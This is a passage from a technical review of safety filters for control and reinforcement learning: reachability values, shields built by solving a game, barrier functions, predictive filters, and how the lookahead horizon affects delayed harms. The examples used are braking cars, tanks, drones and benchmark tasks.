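A barrier built on one manoeuvre can be too strict. A barrier that considers only braking would require 40 metres even if the car could steer round the truck. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* considers every possible sequence of actions. Let g(x) be a safety margin, such as the gap, that is negative exactly in the failure set. Each sequence of actions starting from x has a smallest margin over time, and the *value* V(x) is the largest of these minima.

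Computers find V by working backwards from the margin:

V₀(x) = g(x)

V_(N+1)(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V_N(f(x, u)) }

Each pass extends the period covered by one step. Here are the values for the simpler car with one-second steps, travelling at 20 metres per second:

| N | V_N at a gap of 40 m | V_N at a gap of 20 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | −10 |
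| 4 | 10 | −10 |

The second pass shows that the car can no longer stop from 20 metres. The states with V_N ≥ 0 are the set F_N of the previous section. The passes converge at the same time as those sets or later, because V also records by how much each state is safe or unsafe. Once V has converged, the states with V ≥ 0 are the viability kernel.

A filter that uses values from an early pass looks no further ahead than one that simulates the same number of steps. For the smoothly braking car at 20 metres per second and a gap of 35 metres, the value is +5 over 2 seconds but −5 over an unlimited period. Computing values in advance therefore doesn't by itself give a filter a long effective horizon. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), for example, a nonnegative value certifies safety only up to a stated final time. *CN-CBF* (2026), by contrast,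 uses converged values as targets to train neural networks as barriers for robot navigation.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. The equation can also include disturbances. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the calculation as a game in which the controller maximises the margin and the disturbance minimises it. The disturbance can respond to the controller's current action. Wind doesn't really do this, but it could happen to be the worst possible wind for whatever the controller does. If the car's brakes may deliver anything between 4 and 5 metres per second per second, the worst case is 4, and the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40.

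Bansal and colleagues also distinguish a reachable set, which covers failures at exactly the end of a period, from a reachable tube, which covers failures at any time during it. If two aircraft come too close in the second minute but are far apart again by the fifth, the five-minute set can omit that failure. A safety filter therefore needs the tube.

The main obstacle is the size of the calculation. The usual method stores V on a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) attributes classical reachability's limitation to systems with few variables to this growth. With 100 grid points per variable, storing V for the car's gap and speed requires 10,000 values. Six variables require a trillion values, or about four terabytes at four bytes each, and a seventh multiplies that by 100. Bansal and colleagues describe ways to split some systems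 into smaller parts, but these depend on the system's structure.

### Shields that solve a game in advance

When the number of states is finite, the backward calculation always ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses this to build a shield from a safety rule and an *abstraction*, a simplified finite model of everything the environment might do. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen.

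Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. If a planner opens it at 94 litres, the tank may be full three seconds later, and the valve can't close before then. The shield therefore stops the planner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps an open valve from closing until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow could otherwise empty it.

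A computer finds these limits by solving a *safety game*. In each round, the environment picks any observation that the abstraction allows, and the system answers with an action. The solver starts with all the safe states and deletes any state where some observation would leave the system with no action leading to a remaining state. It repeats this until a pass deletes no states, which must happen eventually because the tank game has only 602. The remaining states form the *winning region*, from which the system can stay safe forever. At runtime, the shield only has to look up which actions keep the system in the winning region.

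Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield prevents every violation of the rule. They also prove that it blocks an action only if some behaviour consistent with the abstraction could then cause a violation that no later action can prevent. Blocking does not depend on how likely that behaviour is, so the shield blocks an action even if the chance of such a violation is one in a million.

A finite abstraction makes an unlimited effective horizon practical, but both proofs hold only if the abstraction is right. The construction counts the game as won whenever the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, so the shield offers no protection against events that its designer left out. If the pipe really delivers 3 litres per second, for example, the shield will let a planner open the valve at 93 litres, and the tank can take in 9 litres and overflow within three seconds.

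### Invalid barriers

A barrier filter has the same dependence on its model, and its barrier function may also fail to meet the definition. The induction needs every state in the set to have an action that passes, and a designer can't test infinitely many states. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows how to check finitely many sample states and use limits on how fast the functions can change to cover the states between them. This makes the certified set smaller, and the set can be empty if a tolerance in the method is too large.

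*Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) proves that a discrete-time barrier function exists for a set exactly when the system never leaves that set. So if a set is safe, a search for a barrier function can succeed in principle, though the theorem gives little help in finding one.

Combining valid barriers can produce an invalid one. Squires and colleagues combine several barriers by taking the smallest, and prove that the result is valid if one action satisfies all of them. Suppose a car has a stationary truck ahead and another truck with weak brakes close behind. Braking hard satisfies the barrier for the truck ahead, and keeping speed satisfies the one for the truck behind, but there may be no action that satisfies both.

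A guarantee can also fail if the filter updates too slowly. Many designers derive a barrier in continuous time and then run the filter in steps, which is reliable only if the steps are short. Squires and colleagues cite an earlier simulation that had to run at 200 updates per second to avoid collisions. Deriving the barrier in discrete time avoids this problem, but then finding the closest safe action can be too hard to do in real time, even for a linear system.

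### Variables that the barrier leaves out

A valid barrier can keep its promise while another part of the system fails. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate this with three variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a·x₃

The constant a determines whether x₃ decays or grows on its own. The filter must keep x₁ nonnegative, and it uses a high-order CBF with constants 2 and 3. The planner is a standard controller that steers all three variables to a target.

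With a = −1, the filter intervenes slightly and the system still reaches its target. With a = 1, x₁ stays nonnegative but x₃ grows without limit. The first layer of the barrier requires x₂ ≥ −2x₁, and x₁ is also nonnegative, so 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative. Once x₃ is positive, it therefore grows at least as fast as it would on its own, which is more than 20,000-fold in ten units of time. To bring x₃ down, the planner would have to reduce x₁ faster than the filter allows. Without the filter, the same planner brought the system to its target and kept x₁ nonnegative throughout, so the filter caused the only failure in this example.

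Choi and colleagues call variables like x₃ the *internal state*. Roughly, they say a barrier satisfies a *minimum-phase* condition if inputs that respect the barrier constraint can still steer the internal state to a steady value. They prove that, under this condition and some further assumptions, at least one permitted way of controlling the system keeps every variable bounded. For linear systems with a single input, the condition holds only if the internal state settles by itself. It does not settle when a = 1, so they conclude that a designer must not use this filter in that case.

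The theorem doesn't guarantee that every planner behind the filter will keep the internal state bounded. In a second simulation, a cart balances a pole that must stay within 60 degrees of upright. An ordinary barrier filter kept the pole within this limit, but the cart drifted away. After Choi and colleagues added control designed to steady the cart, it still drifted when the barrier's rate constant was 2, but not when the constant was 10. A higher constant makes a barrier less restrictive and, as they put it, more myopic, so the cart drifted under the setting that was more cautious about the pole.

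Adding a second input, a motor to turn the pole, let a filter with a stability condition keep both the pole and the cart in bounds. All these results assume that the inputs have no limits, and Choi and colleagues expect real limits to make the internal state harder to stabilise.

A barrier filter can thus have an unlimited effective horizon for the pole's angle and none for the cart's position. If running off the end of the track counts as a failure, a barrier for the angle alone isn't enough, even if the designer has verified it carefully.

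### Barriers from invariant sets and from data

For linear systems with convex limits, even those with many variables, engineers have good methods for computing sets of states that a controller can keep the system in forever. Wabersich and colleagues, whose motor-drive filter appeared earlier, turn any such set into a barrier. They find the factor by which the set must be scaled around the origin to put the state on its edge, and subtract that factor from 1. The barrier is 1 at the origin, 0.2 on the edge of a copy shrunk to 80 per cent, and 0 on the edge of the set itself.

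The barrier is valid because multiplying a linear system's state and action by 0.8 also multiplies the resulting state by 0.8. A state on the edge of the 80 per cent copy is 0.8 times some state y on the edge of the full set, and some action at y keeps the system in the full set. Taking 0.8 times that action at the original state therefore keeps the system in the 80 per cent copy, so the margin doesn't fall.

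With γ = 1, the filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the set, and lower values slow the system's approach to the edge. If a disturbance pushes the system out, an extended version of the filter steers it back, as long as it is still in a larger set designed for this purpose. Wabersich and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chain of pendulums with ten state variables, far too many for an ordinary grid. On the motor drive, the calculation took at most 28 of the 150 microseconds available. The starting set can also be the set of states from which a model predictive controller can find a plan, so that the one-step test takes a whole plan into account.

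Nonlinear systems with many variables need another approach. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, prove that the converged reachability value V is itself a discrete-time CBF. By the recursion, V(x) is never greater than the best value available one step later, so some action always keeps the margin from falling. They then define Q(x, u) as the best achievable worst-case margin if the system takes action u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards, and write the barrier condition as

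Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − γ) V(x)

Checking an action with Q requires no model of the dynamics, because Q already includes the action's effect. A neural network can learn Q by trial and error. But the proof covers only the exact values of Q, and training uses a discount factor, which gives distant failures less weight than near ones.

Oh and colleagues trained a barrier filter of this kind in a racing simulator on 133 measurements per step, for more than three weeks on a single graphics card. The planners were 83 people, who drove with this filter, no filter, or a filter that used the same learned values but took over completely at the last moment. Driving with the barrier filter was safer than driving with no filter and at least as safe as driving with the last-moment filter. Drivers also felt more in control with the barrier filter than with the last-moment one and found its interventions smoother.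 Because both filters looked equally far ahead, the differences drivers noticed came from how early and how gently each one intervened.

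## How do filters that simulate forward work, and what does a longer horizon add?

Designers have to find a barrier function before the system runs, which can be very hard for a large nonlinear system. A *predictive safety filter* needs only a set of states known to be safe, often a small one, and at every step it searches for a trajectory into that set.

### One cycle of a predictive safety filter

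Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their filter for planners that learn by trial and error. It uses a dynamics model, a horizon H and a *terminal safe set* with a controller that keeps the system safe once it enters the set. For a car, the set could contain every state in which it is stationary and has not hit anything, and the controller would only have to keep the brakes on.

In each cycle, the filter predicts the state that would follow the planner's proposed action. From that state, it searches for H − 1 further actions that keep the system out of the failure set and leave it in the terminal safe set. If it finds them, it passes the proposal and stores them as the *backup plan*. If it doesn't, it looks for the smallest change to the proposal that makes a backup plan possible. If that fails, it uses the backup plan from the previous step.

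Apart from the fallback, this is a single optimisation problem. Given the current state x and the proposal u_p, the filter chooses actions u₀, …, u_(H−1) that minimise

‖u₀ − u_p‖

subject to x₀ = x, x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), no x_i in the failure set, and x_H in the terminal safe set. Only the first action counts in the objective, so the rest of the plan can be as rough as necessary. The plan for a car may end in an emergency stop at every step of a journey without the car ever making one.

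This example again uses the car with one-second steps, travelling at 20 metres per second with a gap of 60 metres. The horizon is 5, and the planner always proposes to hold speed.

| Action | Plan at a gap of 60 m | Plan one second later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | hold: 20 m/s, gap 40 m | brake: 15 m/s, gap 25 m |
| 2 | brake: 15 m/s, gap 25 m | brake: 10 m/s, gap 15 m |
| 3 | brake: 10 m/s, gap 15 m | brake: 5 m/s, gap 10 m |
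| 4 | brake: 5 m/s, gap 10 m | brake: stopped, gap 10 m |
| 5 | brake: stopped, gap 10 m | stay: stopped, gap 10 m |

The filter passes the first proposal because the car can still stop afterwards. It rejects the second and makes the car brake, because the proposal would leave 20 metres of road when the car needs 30 to stop. The new plan is the old one without its first action and with "stay" added at the end.

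### Why the filter always has a plan

The same step proves that the filter never gets stuck. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, give the argument in a few lines. Suppose the filter has found actions u₀, …, u_(H−1) that lead through the states x₁, …, x_H, with x_H in the terminal safe set. The system carries out u₀ and arrives at x₁. Now consider the sequence

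u₁, u₂, …, u_(H−1), u_f

where u_f is the terminal controller's action at x_H. The first H − 1 actions lead through x₂, …, x_H, which the filter has already checked. The last one keeps the system in the terminal safe set, because the controller was designed to do that. So the filter has at least one valid plan at x₁, and by the same reasoning it has one at every later step. This is the recursive feasibility that a purely simulating filter gets only if its horizon is at least the required lookahead. Here it holds for any H, even H = 1.

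The guarantee holds even if the planner always proposes the most dangerous action available, because the proof doesn't depend on what the planner proposes. The proof does require a correct model, a valid plan at the start and a safe terminal set.

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes an earlier version for linear systems, in which the terminal controller may let the system leave the terminal set as long as it keeps the system out of the failure set from then on. For a drone, the terminal set could be the top of a clear landing path, which the drone leaves as soon as it starts to descend. Appending u_f may then lead out of the terminal set, and the filter may find no new plan of full length. In that case, it carries out the rest of the old plan, one action at a time, and then hands over to the terminal controller.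 If it finds a new full-length plan along the way, it gives control back to the planner.

### Errors in the model

A real system won't arrive exactly at x₁. Wabersich and Zeilinger deal with this by making the limits stricter for later steps of the plan, so that small errors still leave room for a correction. If the limits are scaled to 1, the plan must stay within 1 − ε_i at step i, where

ε₀ = 0 and ε_(i+1) = ε_i + ε·√(ρ^i)

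The number ε sets the size of the safety margin, and ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller can bring the system back to its planned path. The filter also avoids plans that use states and actions where the model is too uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if the remaining model errors are small enough and a plan exists at the start, the system stays safe forever with a probability the designer chooses.

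In a test of the filter, a planner had to learn to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down (0 degrees) to upright (180 degrees) without ever passing 185 degrees. The terminal safe set contained only slow movements within 30 degrees of hanging down, where the terminal controller does nothing. With a horizon of 20 steps, the pendulum reached upright after eight attempts and broke no limits, while the same learning method without the filter did break them. The filter therefore let the planner work far outside the terminal set, as long as the pendulum could return to it within the horizon.

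The safety margin reduces this freedom. In the pendulum test, ε was 0.02 and ρ was 0.99, so ε₂₀ was about 0.38. The filter required each plan to end within limits about 38 per cent tighter than those of the terminal set.

A gust of wind that is stronger than the designer allowed for can still push the system into a state from which no plan exists. The optimisation problem then has no solution, just when the system most needs one. For this case, the 2021 paper adds a second problem, which allows violations and makes them as small as possible:

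h_PB(x) = minimum of α·ξ_H + ‖ξ₀‖ + ‖ξ₁‖ + … + ‖ξ_(H−1)‖

Here ξ_i is the amount by which step i of a plan breaks its limit, ξ_H is the amount by which the plan misses the terminal set, and α is a large weight. The function is zero wherever a plan without violations exists and positive elsewhere. Wabersich and Zeilinger call it a *predictive control barrier function*. They prove that it meets a version of the barrier condition in which lower values are safer, if the terminal set comes from its own barrier function and α is large enough. The filter can then steer the system back into the safe set from a larger surrounding region.

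The simulation used a car that had to stay within 2 metres of the centre line at about 5 metres per second, with a horizon of 50 steps of 0.05 seconds. The car started outside its limits, at the outermost points from which the theorem guarantees recovery, and returned within them every time. This is useful for a limit such as a lane boundary, which a car can cross and come back from, but not for preventing a collision.

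The function also connects the two kinds of filter. It reduces a whole search to one number for each state, and a neural network can learn to approximate that number because it changes continuously. A filter could then use the network to check one step while still accounting for 50 steps, subject to the network's error.

### A short horizon that permits too much or too little

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that, without the terminal condition, a plan can satisfy every limit and still end at high speed in front of an obstacle just beyond the horizon. When the condition is included, a filter with a short horizon blocks some safe actions because the system couldn't reach the terminal set within the horizon.

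The smoothly braking car shows both effects, again with a terminal safe set that contains only stationary cars. The times below start after the planner's action.

| Time simulated | No terminal condition: gaps wrongly accepted at 20 m/s | Car must be stationary at the end: top speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 17.5 to 40 m | 5 m/s |
| 2 s | 30 to 40 m | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 37.5 to 40 m | 15 m/s |
| 4 s | none | 20 m/s |

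A car that must be able to stop within 2 seconds can never exceed 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, even on an empty motorway. It won't hit the truck, though, because the filter makes sure it has the 10 metres it needs to stop from its top speed.

The two filters also accept different sets of states. F_N, the set of states with a failure-free path of N steps, shrinks as N grows. Let R_N be the set of states from which the system can reach the terminal safe set in N steps without a failure on the way. If the terminal controller keeps the system in the terminal set, R_N can only grow with N, because adding the controller's next action to any N-step plan gives a plan of N + 1 steps. The system can also stay safe forever from any state in R_N, so every R_N is contained in the viability kernel, which is itself contained in every F_N.

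At 20 metres per second, the car with one-second steps needs four steps to stop, so R₀ to R₃ contain no states at that speed. R₄ contains every gap of 30 metres or more, which is exactly the kernel at that speed. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) uses a lemma that applies beyond cars of this kind, to any set in which a backup controller can keep the system. The states from which that controller safely reaches the set in a given time form a larger set, and some controller can keep the system in that larger set too.

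With a longer horizon, a filter without a terminal condition accepts fewer states from which failure is inevitable. A filter with a terminal condition already accepts none of these states, so the extra steps give the planner more freedom instead. Shortening the horizon to save computing time therefore reduces safety in the first filter and performance in the second.

A longer horizon doesn't always recover the whole kernel. In the earlier doubling example, a controller can hold the number at 1 forever but can't bring it back to zero. If the terminal safe set is a small region around zero, the filter will never accept a value of 1, however many steps it simulates.

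Many engineers leave out the terminal condition anyway. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) describes this as common where a terminal set is hard to construct while the system runs, and notes that controllers without one are still highly effective in practice. Its filter checks safety over a finite period, using only what the robot can currently perceive. Passing this check doesn't guarantee that the robot will still have a safe action after it next senses its surroundings. Such controllers may not work as well on systems that are less forgiving than the braking car.

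### Larger terminal sets

Designers can also keep the horizon short and enlarge the terminal set. Suppose the terminal set for the smoothly braking car consists of all states in which the car is moving at 10 metres per second or less and has enough road left to stop. With 2 simulated seconds, the top speed the filter allows rises from 10 to 20 metres per second. A car starting at 20 brakes for 2 seconds, covers 30 metres, and enters the terminal set at 10 metres per second if it has at least 10 metres left. The filter therefore requires 40 metres of road, the same as the full stopping distance.

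When the terminal set is as large as possible, it is the viability kernel, and a horizon of 1 is enough, as with the table of stopping distances. Predictive filters are useful when a designer can find some safe set but not the largest one.

*From Raw Data to Safety* (Bajelani and van Heusden, 2024) shows how much the terminal set matters at a very short horizon. Its filter predicts by combining stretches of recorded inputs and outputs instead of using an explicit model, which works for linear systems if the recording is varied enough. An earlier version required each plan to end at a single resting point, and with a short horizon it corrected the planner so much that it interfered with learning.

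Their test system behaves like an object on a track. Its position must stay between −1 and 1, its velocity can change by at most 0.1 per step, and each command takes effect one step late. The horizon is six steps. Even without the delay, an object that starts and ends at rest can move at most 0.09 in that time. A filter that requires a return to the centre within six steps therefore can't let the object rest more than 0.09 from it, although the position limit is 1.

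Bajelani and van Heusden enlarge the terminal set by adding states that the filter has already found to be safe. Any state with a valid backup plan is safe, so the filter can use it as a destination for later plans. For a linear system with convex limits, any weighted average of safe states is also safe, so the set grows quickly. One version of the method collects states that the system visits, while the other collects states from computed backup plans and needs no further experiments.

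In the simulation, the version that learns during operation let the object reach the edge of its permitted range after about 50 seconds, with the horizon still at 6. Both versions ended with the same terminal set. The result shows what a larger terminal set can do when the data contain no noise. Bajelani and van Heusden leave the effect of noise on these sets to future work.

Controllers that plan for themselves also benefit when their plans can end anywhere in a set instead of only at one point. In one test in *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026), also with a horizon of 6, this change cut the running cost from 48.2 to 15.7. The paper predicts that the difference will disappear at long horizons, because the controller then has time to approach the point gradually.

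When a robot moves among obstacles, the states in which it can stay safe depend on where the obstacles are, so a terminal set computed for one room may be wrong in the next. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* identifies the main challenge as constructing a valid terminal set while the robot is moving. Requiring the robot to stop is an easier solution, but it limits the robot's speed, as it does the car's.

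### Choosing the backup plan

Searching through all sequences of H actions takes time. *gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) searches only for the time at which to switch from the planner's trajectory to a fixed backup controller. The filter receives a whole trajectory from the planner and simulates the robot following it up to a candidate switching time, then following the backup controller. The switching time is valid if the simulated path stays safe and reaches the backup controller's safe set by the end of the simulation. The filter picks the latest valid switching time and commits the robot to that path.

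At the next step, the filter tries again with the planner's latest trajectory. As long as it keeps finding valid paths, the switching time keeps moving into the future, and the robot never reaches it. If the filter finds none, the robot stays on the last committed path, which ends with the backup controller. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the robot is then safe for all future time, even though the filter simulates only a finite period. In their simulations, the filter ran about three to ten times faster than model predictive control.

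One example is a drone that traces the edge of a wildfire. The fire spreads at an unknown speed, but the filter's designer knows an upper limit on that speed. The drone can see only part of the fire, and it must neither enter the fire nor let the fire surround it. The backup controller flies straight away from the fire, faster than the fire can spread. The terminal safe set therefore moves over time. It consists of the states in which the drone is far enough from the fire and already flying away fast enough.

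This works only because the drone is faster than the fire. The car on the narrow road had no such backup controller because it was slower in reverse than the truck. Agrawal and colleagues list the need for a backup controller as the main limitation of their method. They also assume that the robot never mistakes an unsafe region for a safe one. If the wind drives the fire faster than the assumed limit, a committed path may lead into the flames.

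Gatekeeper's backup controller is fixed for each cycle, and a badly chosen one can hinder the planner. The same is true of model predictive shielding, which tests whether the backup policy could bring the system to a safe rest within N steps of the planner's action. If that policy is "brake", a robot heading for an obstacle will stop in front of it, start again and stop again.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) keeps this test but changes what happens when an action fails it. The shield searches for a sequence of recovery actions, each of which must lead to a state that passes the same N-step test. It picks the sequence with the highest reward over the next n steps plus the learning planner's estimate of the reward after that. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence, and the planner learns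 from it. If the search finds no such sequence, the old backup policy takes over.

The shield therefore has two horizons. N determines which states count as recoverable, and n, which was 5 in the experiments, determines how well the robot does its task while recovering. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, if the search is thorough enough, the reward lost during recovery is at most proportional to γ^n, where γ is the planner's discount factor. At γ = 0.99, going from n = 0 to n = 5 lowers this limit by only about 5 per cent, so with a short search, performance during recovery depends heavily on the learned estimate.

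They compared the two kinds of shield on 13 simulated tasks. On the five tasks with a static environment, neither shield had to intervene. The other eight had moving obstacles, such as rotating circular walls with a small opening that the robot had to pass through. On these eight, the new shield intervened an average of about 21 times per episode and the ordinary one about 90 times, a reduction of 76 per cent. (The text of the paper gives 24.7 and 124.1, but these figures don't match its table of results or the 76 per cent.) The new shield also earned a higher reward on seven of the eight tasks and the same reward on the other.

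The biggest difference came on a task with two thick rotating walls. The ordinary shield intervened 240 times per episode and kept pushing the robot back out of the first opening, and the robot ended with a reward of −0.9. The new shield intervened 24 times, and the robot's reward was 13.0.

Both shields use the same test of recoverability, and both guarantee that no failure occurs, given a perfect model without randomness. The results are therefore about getting more work done at the same level of safety. Three learning methods without a shield averaged up to 12 safety violations per episode on the moving-obstacle tasks, which gives an idea of what the test prevents.

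The search also takes time, averaging 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code when the shield intervened. That is four times as long as a car making ten decisions per second can wait. In a further test on one task, a shallower search eventually performed as well as a deeper one, although a depth of 1 did not work.

### Looking ahead to make smaller corrections

A predictive filter solves an optimisation problem whose constraints limit the actions it may choose and whose objective determines which of those it chooses. Designers can change one without the other. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), for example, uses the same set of constraints, including a terminal safe set, for several filters.

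The filter's objective can have its own horizon. In the standard filter, it covers only the next action, so the filter lets the planner drive the system right up to a limit before correcting it sharply. The planner then heads for the limit again, and the repeated corrections make the system shake, which engineers call *chattering*.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduce it by adding up the corrections over the next M steps. Their filter minimises

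w(0)‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w(1)‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w(M−1)‖π(x_(M−1)) − u_(M−1)‖²

where π(x_j) is the action that the planner is expected to propose j steps from now, and the weights w(j) fall by 15 per cent per step. M = 1 gives the standard filter. The constraints cover H steps whatever the value of M, so the filter accepts exactly the same set of first actions as before, and the proof of recursive feasibility doesn't change.

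They tested this on a Crazyflie, a very small drone. Its planner tried to follow a path that swung 1.5 metres to either side, but the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres and below half a metre per second. H was 10 steps, or 0.4 seconds. These are averages over five flights:

| | M = 1 | M = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oscillation near the limit | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
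| Overall size of corrections | 2.96 m | 2.03 m |
| Steps with a correction, out of 497 | 76 | 194 |

The corrections are in metres because the planner's commands were target positions. With M = 10, the drone flew much more smoothly. The filter intervened more than twice as often, because it started earlier and made smaller changes. In simulations of a cart with a pole, M = 10 increased computing time by about 60 per cent.

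The filter has to predict what the planner will propose, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do this by running the planner on the model. This works when the planner is a neural network but not when it is a human pilot, whose actions the filter would have to approximate. A wrong prediction makes the filter's corrections worse, but it can't make the filter accept an unsafe action, because the constraints don't depend on the prediction.

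None of this shows that a larger M blocks more harms. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the cart and pole only from starting states from which the standard filter already kept the system within its limits, so the new filter had no failures left to prevent. They suggest that chattering might be dangerous because the safety guarantee assumes a limit on the model's errors, and rapid changes of command can produce errors that nobody measured when building the model. The experiments didn't test whether this happens.

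A barrier filter that checks one step has the same short-sighted objective, and Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, improve it without simulating ahead at all. They train a neural network W to estimate, for each state, the total of all future corrections if the filter chooses them as well as possible. At each step, the filter prefers actions that satisfy

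W(next state) − W(current state) + (size of this correction)² ≤ η + δ

where η is a small tolerance. With a perfect estimate and η = 0, only the best possible actions satisfy this with δ = 0. The filter may exceed the tolerance by any amount δ, at a price in its objective. It may never violate the barrier condition.

Safety doesn't depend on how good the network is, because the filter chooses only from actions that the barrier allows. If W is badly wrong, the filter may correct the planner too much or at the wrong moment. Autenrieb and colleagues prove this safety result and show that the filter has an action available whenever the ordinary barrier filter does. Both proofs make the usual assumptions that the barrier is valid and the model is correct.

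The filter was tested on a simulated drone that had to fly past two spherical obstacles, from 100 starting conditions not used for training. Each flight lasted 90 steps of 0.15 seconds. The comparison filters were an ordinary barrier filter and a predictive one that planned 15 steps ahead with the same barrier conditions.

| Filter | Mean total of squared corrections | Mean computing time per step |
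| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Barrier filter with learned estimate | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive filter, 15 steps | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

The learned estimate reduced the total by 49.5 per cent, and two more networks, trained separately, reduced it by 50.6 and 49.2 per cent. The learned estimate gave most of the benefit of a 15-step search in about an eighth of the computing time.

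In the flight they describe in detail, the ordinary filter passed the planner's first command unchanged because the barrier allowed it. The new filter changed that command slightly, and the total correction over the flight fell from 218 to 94. The smallest distance between the drone and an obstacle grew from 6 to 22 centimetres. The extra distance might prevent a collision if the model were wrong, but the model was exact in these tests. The drone reached its goal safely in all 100 cases with every filter, including the ordinary one, so there were no failures that a longer horizon could have prevented.

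Training and testing used the same obstacle positions and the same fixed controller as the planner. W estimates the corrections this particular planner will need. If the planner changes, for example because it is still learning, the estimate will be out of date and the savings may disappear, but the barrier will work as before.

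## Which delayed harms do shields with limited lookahead miss in experiments?

Many shields for reinforcement learning check what could happen over the next H steps and have no terminal safe set, so their effective horizon is exactly H. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) points out that an agent behind such a shield can start in a safe state and still fail if more than H steps pass between the action that causes the failure and the failure itself. In experiments, the length of H has determined the results on some tasks but had no effect on others.

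### Ten horizons on five tasks

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained agents behind a shield, using ten different horizons from 6 to 200 steps. The shield had information on which states can follow which, but estimated the probabilities from the agent's experience. It updated its estimates every 1,000 episodes (runs of a task from start to finish). It kept a range of plausible values for each probability and assumed the worst ones.

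An action passes if, by these estimates, its safest continuation has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding failure for H steps. If no action passes, the shield allows any action whose chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the best available. It keeps no record of risks the agent has already taken. During training, the agent also chose an action at random 5 per cent of the time, bypassing the shield so that the agent could learn about options the shield would have blocked.

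After training, Brorholt and colleagues calculated the probability that the final policy would produce an unsafe episode. These are averages over 100 training runs:

| H | Crossroads | Gravity | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 12 | 40.1% | 33.3% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 8.3% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
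| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| 150 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 8.3% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% |

### One choice, then a hundred steps

In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its road for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other gives more reward, but at each step the agent may enter an unsafe state. Without a shield, the agent took the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. Shields with horizons of up to 75 did not change this figure or the agent's reward of 9.57. When the shield's horizon was 100 or more, the agent took the safe road, had no unsafe episodes and received a reward of 5.12.

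A designer who tested horizons of 6, 12, 25, 50 and 75 would have got the same result each time, and could reasonably have concluded that lookahead doesn't matter on this task.

It isn't clear why the change comes so late. If the risk were the same at every step, a 40.1 per cent risk over 100 steps would mean about 0.51 per cent per step and about 6 per cent over 12 steps. The 12-step risk would exceed the shield's limit, so a horizon of 12 should have been enough to block the risky road. Pessimistic estimates should have made the shield block it at an even shorter horizon. The results would make sense if most of the risk lay in the last quarter of the road, but the task description doesn't include this detail. Brorholt and colleagues note only that the agent prefers the more rewarding road at horizons of up to 75. The experiment therefore places the switch somewhere above 75 and no later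 than 100.

The agent had little reason of its own to avoid the risky road. Its discount factor was 0.9, which by the usual rule of thumb gives a planning horizon of about 10 steps. A penalty 100 steps away has a weight of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so even a penalty of 10,000 points would count for less than a third of a point at the crossroads. Brorholt and colleagues penalised unsafe episodes strongly, but the more frequent rewards outweighed the penalties. If the harm comes mostly at the end of the road, neither the planner nor the filter at H = 75 looked far enough ahead to account for it.

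### A horizon that buys safety gradually

The gravity task rewards the agent for visiting a series of checkpoints near a gravity well. At every step the well may drag the agent closer, and this becomes more likely the nearer the agent is. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can end the episode early at either of two exits. Without a shield, the agent crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes and earned 30.35. Here every increase in H made the agent safer, at a price:

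| Change in H | Fall in unsafe episodes | Fall in reward | Reward lost per percentage point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
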